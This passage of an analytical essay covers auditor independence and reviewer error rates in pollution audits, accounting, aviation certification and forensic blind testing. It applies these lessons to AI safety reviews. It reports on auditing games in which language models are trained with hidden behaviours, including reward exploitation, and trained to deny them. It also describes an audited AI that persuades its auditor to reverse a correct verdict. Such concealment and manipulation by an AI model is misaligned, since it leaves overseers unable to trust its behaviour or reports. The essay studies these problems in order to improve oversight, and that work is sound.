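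The last two rows follow from the first two if auditors never reported a violation that didn't exist. If they sometimes did, the true figures are worse.

Under the old rules, the regulator could learn very little from a clean reading. It lowered the chance of a violation from about 44% to 34% at best, whereas under the new rules it could lower the chance from about 38% to 8%. The outside auditors whom the plants paid exposed at most 35% of the violations, far below the 90% that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed for such firms.

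Some of the gap has other causes. Emissions vary from week to week, and plants knew when the auditor would visit but not when the colleges would, so they could have run their filters specially for the audit. About a third of plants submitted no audit in a given year, though correcting for this changed the results little. The colleges also didn't visit a random sample of plants under the old rules, because the researchers gave priority to clients of auditors who also worked under the new rules. But none of this easily explains why 73% of dust readings were just under the limit.

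Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' audits under the two sets of rules and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit under the new rules, compared with 15 points across all firms. The same firms, presumably with much the same staff and equipment, reported differently under different rules, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme.

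In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, dependence affects only whether a reviewer reports a fault. In Gujarat it seems to have also affected whether auditors found faults, since an auditor who never takes a sample can't find what it would show. Removing a conflict of interest is therefore more valuable than the model implies, at least where reviewers miss faults because looking is expensive and the client would prefer that they not look.

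### Cleaner plants, and what to credit

About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

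The size of the reduction depends on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, because the plants involved had a history of violations.

The dirtiest plants responded most, which makes sense given how the regulator treated high readings. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up over 70% of its responses to readings more than ten times the limit, but under 10% of its responses to readings less than one and a half times the limit. More accurate reports apparently changed what a plant did only if the plant had reason to fear the regulator's response.

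The experiment can't show that auditors become honest simply because the auditee stops paying them, since the new rules changed several things at once. These were who chose the auditor, who paid, how much (nearly twice the usual fee), whether anybody checked the work and, later, whether accuracy affected pay. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately.

They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still take a side payment from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would keep winning business, even with some checking. And if the researchers had assigned auditors to plants at the old price, the auditors could not have afforded to do the work.

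Two comparisons suggest that checking the auditors' work mattered, but they provide little evidence on whether it mattered whose money paid the fee. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Audit firms whose work had recently been checked at one plant also reported more accurately at their plants under the old rules, where they may have begun to expect checks too. Neither comparison was randomised, and Duflo and colleagues call the evidence from recent checks tentative.

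### Bias in people who are trying to be fair

An auditor who invents a reading presumably knows it, but some psychologists think that much of the bias in auditing is unconscious and that auditors can't simply decide to stop it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. In one case, a sports shop had sold memberships lasting one year, three years or a lifetime, and had counted all the fees as income for the current year. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering buying into the company.

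The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.037) but small, about 0.4 of a case out of five. But the manipulation was very weak, since there was no real client, fee or future business. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, because their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

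Moore and colleagues chose cases that the accounting rules did not settle, so the result shows that the imagined employer influenced people's judgement, but it does not show which group was right. The investor's auditors may have been too strict.

Two laboratory experiments, each with 112 paid volunteers, were designed to find the cause. The volunteers answered newspaper advertisements and campus flyers, and were in their early twenties on average. They negotiated the sale of an invented company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. All four read the same information about the company.

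After giving open advice to their clients, the advisers each wrote an estimate of the company's value for only the experimenter to see. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of $14 million, the figure given by eight professors of accounting and finance. In the first of these experiments, the sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. In the second, the averages were $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

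Moore and colleagues varied how the advisers earned their money. Some received a flat $9, some a share of the client's gains, and some whatever future business the client chose to give them. The payment method made no significant difference to the advisers' private estimates, and even those on a flat fee favoured their clients. Chatting with clients beforehand, rather than never meeting them, also made no significant difference. But each experiment had only 56 advisers, split into six groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

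The advisers were paid for accuracy in their private estimates, which could not please a client, so Moore and colleagues conclude that the advisers believed their own biased figures. The researchers think that people who take a side come up with arguments for it, which then come to mind more easily than arguments against it. People also tend to adjust their beliefs to match what they have already said in public. If this happens mostly without their awareness, threatening auditors with prison or telling them to be objective won't remove the bias, and the researchers suggest that ending the allegiance to the client may be the only cure.

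"Unconscious" is a little too strong for the bias they found, though, because advisers in the first laboratory experiment knew they were biased but badly underestimated how much. Asked to rate how far their role had biased their private estimate, on a scale from 0 to 10, they answered 4.6 on average. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. The sellers' advisers estimated their bias at $0.89 million, while Moore and colleagues put it at $2.9 million (the average estimate they report implies $3.6 million).

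It may be easier to see bias in others than in oneself. In an interview with the business publication CFO, Moore described participants who grew very suspicious of other people but didn't feel they were subject to bias themselves. Moore suggested appointing a devil's advocate within internal audit.

### How far the laboratory results reach

Every adviser was offered the same $3 bonus for accuracy, which is a weak incentive. Because the amount did not vary, the experiments cannot show whether the bonus reduced the bias at all, or whether $3,000 would have removed it. The advisers had also just spent time arguing for one side, which is not an auditor's job. Only the experiment with the five accounting cases tested auditors in their professional role, and it found a much smaller effect.

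Defenders of the existing system add that real auditors can lose their reputations or face lawsuits. Moore and colleagues accept that none of their participants risked punishment for fraud, but reply that an unhappy client is an immediate and certain problem for an auditor, while a lawsuit is distant and unlikely. It would be a coincidence, they argue, if the two pressures cancelled out exactly. This is a good answer to the claim that real auditors have no bias, but it doesn't establish how large the bias is.

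Alternatively, advisers may not have believed their private estimates and just wanted them to match their public advice. Moore and colleagues answer that working professionals have even more reason to be consistent. That seems right, but then the bias need not be unconscious, and a large enough reward for accuracy might correct it after all.

In Gujarat, better incentives mostly stopped auditors from favouring their clients in pollution readings. Duflo and colleagues present their experiment there as a test of whether auditors' ties to their clients can survive a change in incentives. They cite earlier work by Bazerman and others arguing that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial towards clients.

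But I don't expect this to settle the question for other kinds of audit, because auditors can't easily deceive themselves about a dust reading.

Whether a lifetime membership fee counts as this year's income leaves much more room for interpretation. According to Martin's summary, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, a 2002 article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, argued that slight ambiguity is enough to bias judgement. The two sets of results fit together if incentives work well on things a reviewer can measure and less well on things they have to interpret, but neither study tested this directly.

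### Reviewers on the company's payroll

Internal auditors check the operations of the company that employs them. In 2015 Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller published a study of the pressure internal auditors face, written for the research foundation of their professional institute. The Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings* describes the study's interviews, focus groups and survey of heads of internal audit in North America. The survey covered 494 of them, according to FM magazine's *“Pervasive” pressure challenges internal audit’s objectivity* (2015).

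Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports that 54.7% of the audit heads had been told at least once to omit or modify an important finding. It also reports that 49.0% had been told not to audit a high-risk area, and 31.5% had been told to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else. Keeping auditors out of a high-risk area is arguably worse than changing a finding, because it leaves no finding to recover later.

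A much larger survey, by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), found less pressure. Of 14,518 respondents in 166 countries, 23% said that someone had directed them to suppress or significantly modify a finding or report they believed to be valid. CFO reported that another 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg added the two groups to get a "pressure score" of 34%. Some of those who declined to answer had probably been pressured, but counting all of them as pressured is a guess.

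The two surveys don't necessarily conflict. Only 26% of the worldwide respondents were heads of internal audit, who are the most likely to receive such an instruction. If 54.7% of those heads had received one, a rate of about 12% among the other respondents would produce the overall 23%. The surveys also differed in region and wording. The IIA distributed its survey link through mailing lists, websites and social media, so its response rate is unknown, and so is whether people with a grievance were more likely to reply.

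Neither survey provides a reporting rate to compare with the 60% that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed for internal teams. An audit head who refused one improper instruction in twenty years and another who gives in every month would both answer yes. Some of the instructions may have been reasonable, since auditors can believe a finding that is wrong. The surveys do show that pressure on internal reviewers is common enough for a company to plan for it.

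### Boeing's certifiers

Boeing employees help certify the company's aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Boeing pays them, but in this work they represent the FAA and must act independently of their employer.

Boeing surveyed these certifiers in November 2016, and a whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. More than 520 people took part, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff. Of the respondents, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, including 31% who reported it more than once. In their comments, they mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their dual role.

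Fortune (2019) gave 29% for what seems to be the same survey. The committee's figure is probably more reliable because its report cites Boeing's presentation of the results.

Boeing's then chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of the employees surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. That figure doesn't measure how many had felt such pressure. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* (2019) noted that the survey covered people working on a range of airliners. A board member said that an internal review had found no undue pressure that would have compromised safety. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, but the survey can't show that pressure on certifiers contributed.

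Boeing later separated the management of its certifiers from its design engineers and business units, and gave the certifiers an ombudsperson. A panel of experts then examined the company for a year, using seven surveys and more than 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* concludes that the changes reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but did not remove them. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first.

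Some certifiers told the panel that managers had treated them differently or reassigned them, according to CNN's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (2024). The panel did not say how many, so this finding can't be compared with the 39%. Some interviewees said Boeing's legal department had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them less candid. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

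Among Boeing employees generally, only 47% responded favourably in May 2024 to the statement that schedule pressures did not cause their team to lower its standards (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024). The other 53% may include people who were neutral.

### What carries over to reviews of AI

An AI company's internal safety reviewers are in a similar position to Boeing's certifiers, but they usually don't have a regulator's authority behind them. Giving them a separate reporting line would help, but the Boeing panel's findings suggest that it also matters who sets their pay and who decides whether they keep their jobs.

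Because there are few AI developers, outside reviewers probably depend more on each client than the auditors in Gujarat did. An audit team there could take on up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client lost about 7% of its work. An evaluator with six equally valuable clients would lose 17%, and many evaluators presumably have fewer than six. An evaluator with two or three clients has a stronger reason to distort its reports to keep a client than the Gujarat auditors who did so.

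Random assignment would also be harder. Dozens of firms in Gujarat could take the same routine measurements, but a team that tests AI models for dangerous biology can't replace one that tests them for hacking. Reviewers also need time to learn a new system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where starting work with a client is expensive, as in financial auditing, although long relationships create other problems.

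Paying evaluators from a shared pool would copy only one part of the Gujarat reform. If developers could still choose their evaluators from the pool's list, lenient evaluators would still win more work. Pooled pay might also fail to remove bias, since the laboratory advisers on a flat fee leaned towards their clients even though they had nothing to gain from it. The Gujarat results support combining a pool with assigned evaluators, fees high enough for them to do the work properly, and regular checks.

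Those checks are the hardest part to copy. Two people who sample the same drain with the same equipment should get similar numbers, and if they don't, somebody has probably made a mistake or lied. A checker repeating a test of an AI system needs the same model version, settings and rule for judging replies. In the invented review of a chatbot safeguard, honest reviewers could disagree about which replies were harmful. If a reviewer's pay depended on agreeing with a checker, the reviewer might learn to guess which count the checker preferred. Moore and colleagues would also expect an honest reviewer to lean towards the client when the evidence is this ambiguous. Pre-registering the rule for judging replies would help with both problems.

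A checker who repeats the reviewer's method will miss whatever that method misses, as the five firms did when they all passed the chatbot safeguard. The colleges in Gujarat used the auditors' procedures, which worked for catching invented readings but would not have exposed a fault in the procedures. A checker who secretly plants a fault knows what the reviewer should find without relying on the reviewer's method.

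## Tests that measure how often reviewers are wrong

### How a planted-fault test works

In a planted-fault test, someone other than the reviewer hides faults in some of the systems under review and keeps a list of them. The reviewer doesn't see the list and ideally doesn't know there is a test. Comparing the reviewer's report with the list shows what share of the faults the reviewer missed and what share of the sound systems the reviewer wrongly flagged.

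A reviewer's detection rate doesn't mean much without the false-alarm rate, and vice versa. Suppose that 20 systems out of 100 have a planted fault. A reviewer who flags all 100 catches every fault but raises 80 false alarms, and one who passes all 100 raises no false alarms but misses every fault. A simple score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives both reviewers zero. A reviewer who flags 14 of the faulty systems and 4 of the sound ones scores 70% − 5%, or 65%. This score treats the two rates as equally important, but a missed weapons fault is much worse than an unnecessary retest, so readers need to see both rates too.

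A test also needs many faults. A reviewer who finds ten out of ten may still miss 26% of faults overall, because someone with that miss rate would find all ten about one time in twenty. By the same standard, finding 20 out of 20 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%, and a reviewer would have to find about 60 out of 60 to bring that upper limit below 5%.

### Fingerprint examiners

Some of the best measurements of reviewer error come from forensic science. Like auditors, forensic examiners study evidence and report a judgement to people who can't easily check it, in their case a court.

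*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of 169 practising examiners, who knew they were being tested. Each examiner received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. The first print in each pair was like those left at crime scenes, and the second came from a known finger. In 520 of the 744 pairs, both prints came from the same finger. Examiners could declare a match, rule out a match, call the comparison inconclusive or reject the first print as unusable. To make the test hard, the researchers searched a database of 580 million fingers for close lookalikes.

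Fingerprint examiners declared a false match in only 6 of 4,083 comparisons (0.1%) of prints from different fingers, but they wrongly ruled out 7.5% of true matches. Although 85% of examiners missed at least one true match this way, 65% said they weren't aware of having done so since their training. People rarely find out about their own misses, so asking reviewers is not a good way to measure how often they miss things.

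Neither years of experience nor certification was significantly associated with an examiner's miss rate, although certified examiners reached more conclusions than uncertified ones. Miss rates varied widely between individuals. One examiner missed 34% of the true matches, though chance exaggerates such differences when each person sees only about 69 matching pairs.

The results also give ρ, the correlation between two reviewers' misses, for people doing their normal kind of work. Ulery and colleagues estimate that two examiners would both wrongly rule out the same true match 0.85% of the time, compared with 0.3% if their errors were independent. Each examiner's own rate is 5.3% when it also counts prints that the examiner rejected as unusable. The correlation formula then gives a ρ of about 0.11, well below the 0.39 that Kohli found among AI judges on a different task. A second examiner would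 repeat about 16% of the first one's misses.

The shared misses came from particular hard pairs, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. In one pair, the print from the known finger was badly distorted, and 15 of 18 examiners wrongly ruled out a match. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner working blind would probably have caught all six.

A later study, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), found similar results with 156 examiners. They missed 4.2% of true matches, compared with 5.3% in the earlier study, and declared a false match in 0.2% of the other pairs. One examiner made most of the false matches. Other examiners repeated 15% of the misses. If this means that a second examiner has a 15% chance of repeating any given miss, ρ is again about 0.11.

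Examiners also sometimes change their decisions when they see the same prints again. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the original examiners on some of the same pairs after about seven months. The examiners repeated roughly 90% of their decisions, and most of the changes were to "inconclusive".

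### Disguised tests in Houston

Ulery and colleagues thought examiners ideally wouldn't know they were being tested, but doubted that this was feasible for laboratories that handle physical evidence. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which mainly serves the city's police, has tested examiners this way since 2015.

*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a laboratory tests its analysts with fake cases. Quality staff who do no casework invent crimes with false names, real street addresses and police case numbers. They buy blood with a known alcohol content, leave their own fingerprints on tools and drink cans, and submit requests in the names of police officers who have agreed to this. The laboratory aims for about 5% of each section's cases to be tests. Analysts know that some cases are tests, but not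 which ones. Anyone who spots a test gets a coffee-shop gift card, and anyone who mistakes a real case for a test pays a dollar.

By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 test cases and recognised 51 of them as tests. They noticed handwriting on forms that was too neat for a police officer, bullets that looked too clean, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner correctly suspected that a gun was from a test because it smelled familiar, although she had never handled it. The quality staff began writing more messily or with their other hand.

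The laboratory judged its analysts' work on all 901 cases satisfactory, but staff still made mistakes. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, so nobody passed the request on. In another, a phone examiner captured only parts of some text messages. The laboratory changed its procedures after both.

The people who plant faults make mistakes too. One analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, because the quality staff had contaminated it. Planted material can also end up in real records. The laboratory disclosed that it had accidentally uploaded two test DNA profiles to the national database, according to the minutes of the Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025). Anyone who plants faults in an AI system needs a reliable way to remove them before the system reaches customers.

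### Counting the answers that say nothing

The Houston results for firearms show why a test must also count the times when a reviewer doesn't reach a conclusion. The examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report 51 disguised cases, with two examiners agreeing on each conclusion. For the comparisons that had a definite right answer, the results were:

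| The truth | Examiners reported a match | Inconclusive | Examiners reported no match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same gun (386 comparisons) | 267 | 119 | 0 |
| Different guns (143 comparisons) | 0 | 106 | 37 |

The examiners never gave a wrong answer, but they gave no answer in 225 of the 529 comparisons, or 43%. They recognised only 26% of the pairs from different guns as different. Neuman and colleagues put the share without an answer at 40.3% because they include 29 items unsuitable for comparison in the total.

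The error rate is 0% or 43%, depending on how one counts the inconclusive results. Counting them all as errors is too harsh, because the laboratory deliberately included damaged bullets and guns that leave poor marks, and an honest examiner should sometimes say that the evidence isn't good enough. But if inconclusive results never count against the examiner, someone who answered "inconclusive" every time would have a perfect record. The statistician Maria Cuellar told Undark (*Rifling Through the Evidence*, 2026) that a student who gave that answer in an exam would not get credit for it.

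Reviewers of AI can avoid errors by reporting that they could not reach a conclusion in the time available. A table with a separate column for such answers shows how often they do this.

The Houston fingerprint tests found a different weakness, a database search that often missed the right person. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers 376 prints in 144 test cases disguised as real ones. Examiners ran most of the prints through a database that returns a list of possible matches. They declared no false matches, and when the right person was on the list they wrongly ruled that person out only twice, according to a summary by CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre. But the list included the right person in only 41.7% of searches. Examiners reported no match for 41% of the test prints even though the source was in the database.

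Almost all of those misses must have come from the search and not from the examiners' comparisons. A test like the 2011 one, which gives examiners two prints to compare, can't detect search failures. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to give a reviewer a suspicious conversation and ask whether it is harmful. This tests the reviewer's judgement but not whether the reviewer would have found the conversation. Planting a fault in the system and leaving the reviewer to find it tests both.

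### Why announced tests understate error

Most tests of examiners are announced, and their results often look very good. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 difficult comparisons. Estimated false-match rates were below 1%, and the rates of wrongly ruling out a true match were 1.9% to 2.9%.

Routine work may be worse than test results suggest, because people take more care with a test. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that a laboratory may measure a test sample several times and report the average, but measure a routine sample only once. There are also anecdotes of laboratories stopping other work and recalibrating their instruments when a test sample arrives. Volunteers may also be better than average, since people who doubt their skill have less reason to take part.

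Examiners can also lower their error rate by calling more comparisons inconclusive. Undark reports that firearms examiners surveyed in 2022 called about 20% of routine cases inconclusive, compared with more than 50% in earlier studies. Part of this gap is probably due to harder material in the studies, since even Houston's disguised tests had a rate of 43%.

*The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and colleagues, including the head of the Houston laboratory, compared the Houston tests that examiners had recognised as tests with those they hadn't. Examiners were 43.5% more likely to say "inconclusive" when they had recognised the test.

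This finding is weaker than it sounds. Only three of the 11 examiners had recognised any of the bullet tests, and only three had recognised any of the cartridge tests. The recognised tests weren't chosen at random, so they may have been harder to judge for other reasons. Other researchers dispute the analysis, and the journal has opened an investigation, according to Undark. Even if the result holds up, it shows only that examiners behaved differently, not that they make more wrong identifications when nobody is testing them.

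Reviewers may make fewer errors when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues report that in 1977, US laboratories received some samples as announced tests and others disguised as routine work. The laboratories had more misses and more false alarms on the disguised samples. Laboratory methods have improved since then, but an AI audit firm facing an announced test would still have good reason to assign its best people and give them extra time.

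### Searching AI models for planted behaviour

AI researchers call these tests auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, the flaw was a hidden objective of exploiting weaknesses in how training rewarded the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

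Four attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often such teams succeed, since three successes are statistically compatible with any rate between 19% and 99%. More data is also hard to collect, because people who have learned the answer can't play again. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic got around this in 2025 by having AI agents search the same model, so the game could be repeated many times.

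Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger set of targets. They trained 56 versions of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as agreeing with users who were wrong, making up citations on AI safety, or slightly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two methods of instilling it with two methods of training the model not to admit it.

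The reviewer was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the target and then wrote ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write many different passages of text, had the target continue them and gave the agent the results.

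The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of targets, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It was 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and had the more effective training against admitting it. In that group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve made the agent less successful. A developer could therefore make its auditors look good by planting faults in a way that makes them easy to find.

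The targets also provide some evidence for Littlewood and Miller's idea of combining methods with different weaknesses. With chat alone, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of conversations from Petri, a program that puts a model through prepared scenarios, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41.

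Suppose a client paid for two searches of each system, and half its systems had one of these flaws and half had the other. If the two searches succeed or fail independently for a given flaw, two chat-only searches would both miss it about 27% of the time. A chat-only search and a search with Petri would both miss it about 15% of the time, even though Petri lowered the agent's average success across all targets from 35.5% to 30.9%. The difference between the two kinds of search is unusually large for these flaws, so the typical gain would be smaller.

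### What the detection rates leave out

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. Every target has a planted behaviour, so the agent can't wrongly flag a sound model, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. The agent did not have a list of the 14 behaviours, but a reviewer who did could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time, more often than the agent did with its best tool.

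False leads showed up indirectly with one tool, which altered the target's internal workings to make it more honest. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent followed up these false admissions instead of more promising leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Some guesses counted as wrong may also have described real flaws, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the flaws that the original model already had.

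It is unclear how well planted behaviours represent natural ones. The researchers instilled each behaviour with a short course of narrow training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. They acknowledge that flaws from ordinary training may be more spread out and harder to find. The agent also knew that every target had something to find, which a real reviewer wouldn't know. But newer models have overtaken Claude Haiku 4.5 and would probably find more.

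All 14 flaws are also tendencies of a single model, but the fault in the invented chatbot safeguard is in how the developer connected two programs.

### AI reviewers and the auditee's explanation

An AI reviewer has no salary or career to protect, but a preference for its own style may still bias it. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, favoured text that it would have written itself. They give the bias as 0.520 without explaining the scale, so readers can't convert the figure into a miss rate. If newer models share the tendency, an AI reviewer may be too generous to reports that a related model wrote.

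The auditee's side of the story may also influence the reviewer. Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment in which one AI system made a decision and another audited it. The 150 cases covered purchasing, exceptions to access rules and disclosures about AI models. In every case, some evidence supported the decision, but not enough to meet the written policy.

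In one case, a company wanted to certify a model for release. The model had a high enough overall score but did badly on support for small businesses. The policy treated such a weakness as important unless the company had disclosed it or had an approved way to handle it. The auditor correctly judged the case suspicious at first. The audited system then conceded that its evidence was incomplete, but argued that it would be reasonable to certify the model, disclose the weakness and do more testing later.

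After replies like this, which contained no new evidence, the auditor wrongly changed its verdict to compliant in 12% of cases, often with caveats. When it had instructions to stay independent and not to accept a polished explanation as evidence, it did so in 4% of cases. In 25 cases where the audited system could not reply, the auditor never made this mistake.

The experiment is small. At least 25 of the 150 cases had no reply, so the 12% represents at most 15 cases. If the true rate without a reply were also 12%, a set of 25 cases would still have no mistakes about 4% of the time. The post also doesn't name the models, so it is hard to know whether the result applies to current ones.

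A more basic problem with the scoring is that an auditor that never changed its verdict would get a perfect score, because the decision was unjustified in every case. Real auditees are sometimes right, so a fuller test would include cases where the explanation points to something the auditor had overlooked, and would count how often the auditor wrongly kept its verdict.

The post suggests a rule that would help in either kind of case. An auditor who has objected that a requirement lacks support could drop the objection only if the auditee supplies evidence for the requirement, or if the auditor explains why the requirement doesn't apply. The post cautions that this may be too strict, because a new analysis of old facts can be a good reason to change one's mind. Even so, requiring the auditor to write down the reason would let someone else judge it.

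### Do measured rates apply to faults that nobody planted?

Critics of these tests object that finding planted faults is weak evidence that a reviewer will find natural ones. The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2024) similarly holds that error rates from existing studies of firearms examination are not a suitable measure of the method's performance.

The objection is stronger for AI because new kinds of fault keep appearing and people can only plant faults they have thought of. For example, a chatbot's safeguard might fail when a harmful request is split over several messages. If neither the reviewer nor the person setting the test thinks of this, the reviewer can find every planted fault and still miss the real one.

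The estimated number of remaining faults can depend heavily on whether real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted faults, along with 7 real ones that nobody knew about. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewer has found 70% of the real faults, so there were about 10 and about 3 remain. But if the reviewer finds real faults only half as often, those 7 are 35% of about 20, and about 13 remain. The test results are the same in both cases, so the client can't tell from them which is true.

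Even a flawed test provides some information about how often a reviewer is wrong, which is missing for an untested reviewer. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* argues that no one can quantify the value of forensic evidence without reliable information on how often the process gives the wrong answer. The Texas Forensic Science Commission recommends showing courts a table of results from tests with known answers, with inconclusive results in their own column, and includes Houston's disguised firearms tests as an example.

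Even a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate puts a limit on how much confidence a clean report can justify. Suppose again that 20% of AI systems have a serious fault and that a reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If the reviewer detects and reports faults at the rate of the AuditBench agent with chat alone, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious fault from 20% to about 15%. The chance falls to about 10% at the rate for the agent's best tool, but only to 17% at the average rate for the hardest targets. None of these is low enough to treat a clean report as proof of safety.

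A client can also learn more from a bad result than from a good one. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. If so, a reviewer who misses most of the planted faults will probably do even worse on a real system. A high score is best read as an upper limit on what the reviewer can do.

An easy test can mislead even when it is used only to rank reviewers, because rankings can change with the kind of fault. In AuditBench, tools that examine or alter a model's internal workings raised the agent's success on the easiest group of targets from 40.2% to 46.9%, on average. On the targets trained more effectively not to admit the behaviour, the same tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

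The practical answer is to plant many kinds of fault, taken from real life where possible. In Houston, the tests became harder to spot after the police began supplying real drugs that were due for destruction. An AI developer could similarly restore old faults in a private copy of its system and ask the reviewer to examine that copy. The most useful faults would be those discovered only after release, because at least one earlier review had missed them.

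## How a reviewer's standards and accuracy change over time

A planted-fault test shows how well a reviewer did on the day of the test. A year later the same reviewer may overlook more faults, or may notice them but no longer think they count. The remedy for this drift depends on its cause.

### When faults become rare

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, which repeats these figures, lists later studies that found the same effect with driving hazards, baggage scans, mammograms and skin lesions.

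Reviewers tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists reading mammograms missed 30% of cancers in the clinic, where cancers are rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when they were common. The effect may be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game about spotting illegal items found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

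In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out how searchers change when targets are rare. They separated sensitivity, which is how well someone can distinguish a target from everything else, from the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before reporting one. The criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

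A reviewer who starts requiring stronger evidence before flagging a fault will raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer faults. If the evidence is normally distributed, as is usually assumed, a reviewer who misses 7% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound cases could start missing 30% and wrongly flagging only 0.5% without becoming any worse at telling faulty cases from sound ones. A client who looked only at false alarms would think the reviewer had improved.

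The shift was larger when people learned after every case whether they had been right, presumably because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. Without feedback, the opposite can happen. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorting ambiguous items put more doubtful ones into a category as it became rarer. Reviewers of AI rarely get immediate feedback, so the increase in missed faults may be smaller than the laboratory figures suggest, and some reviewers may start reporting trivial problems instead. Reading a chatbot's replies is also quite different from searching a picture.

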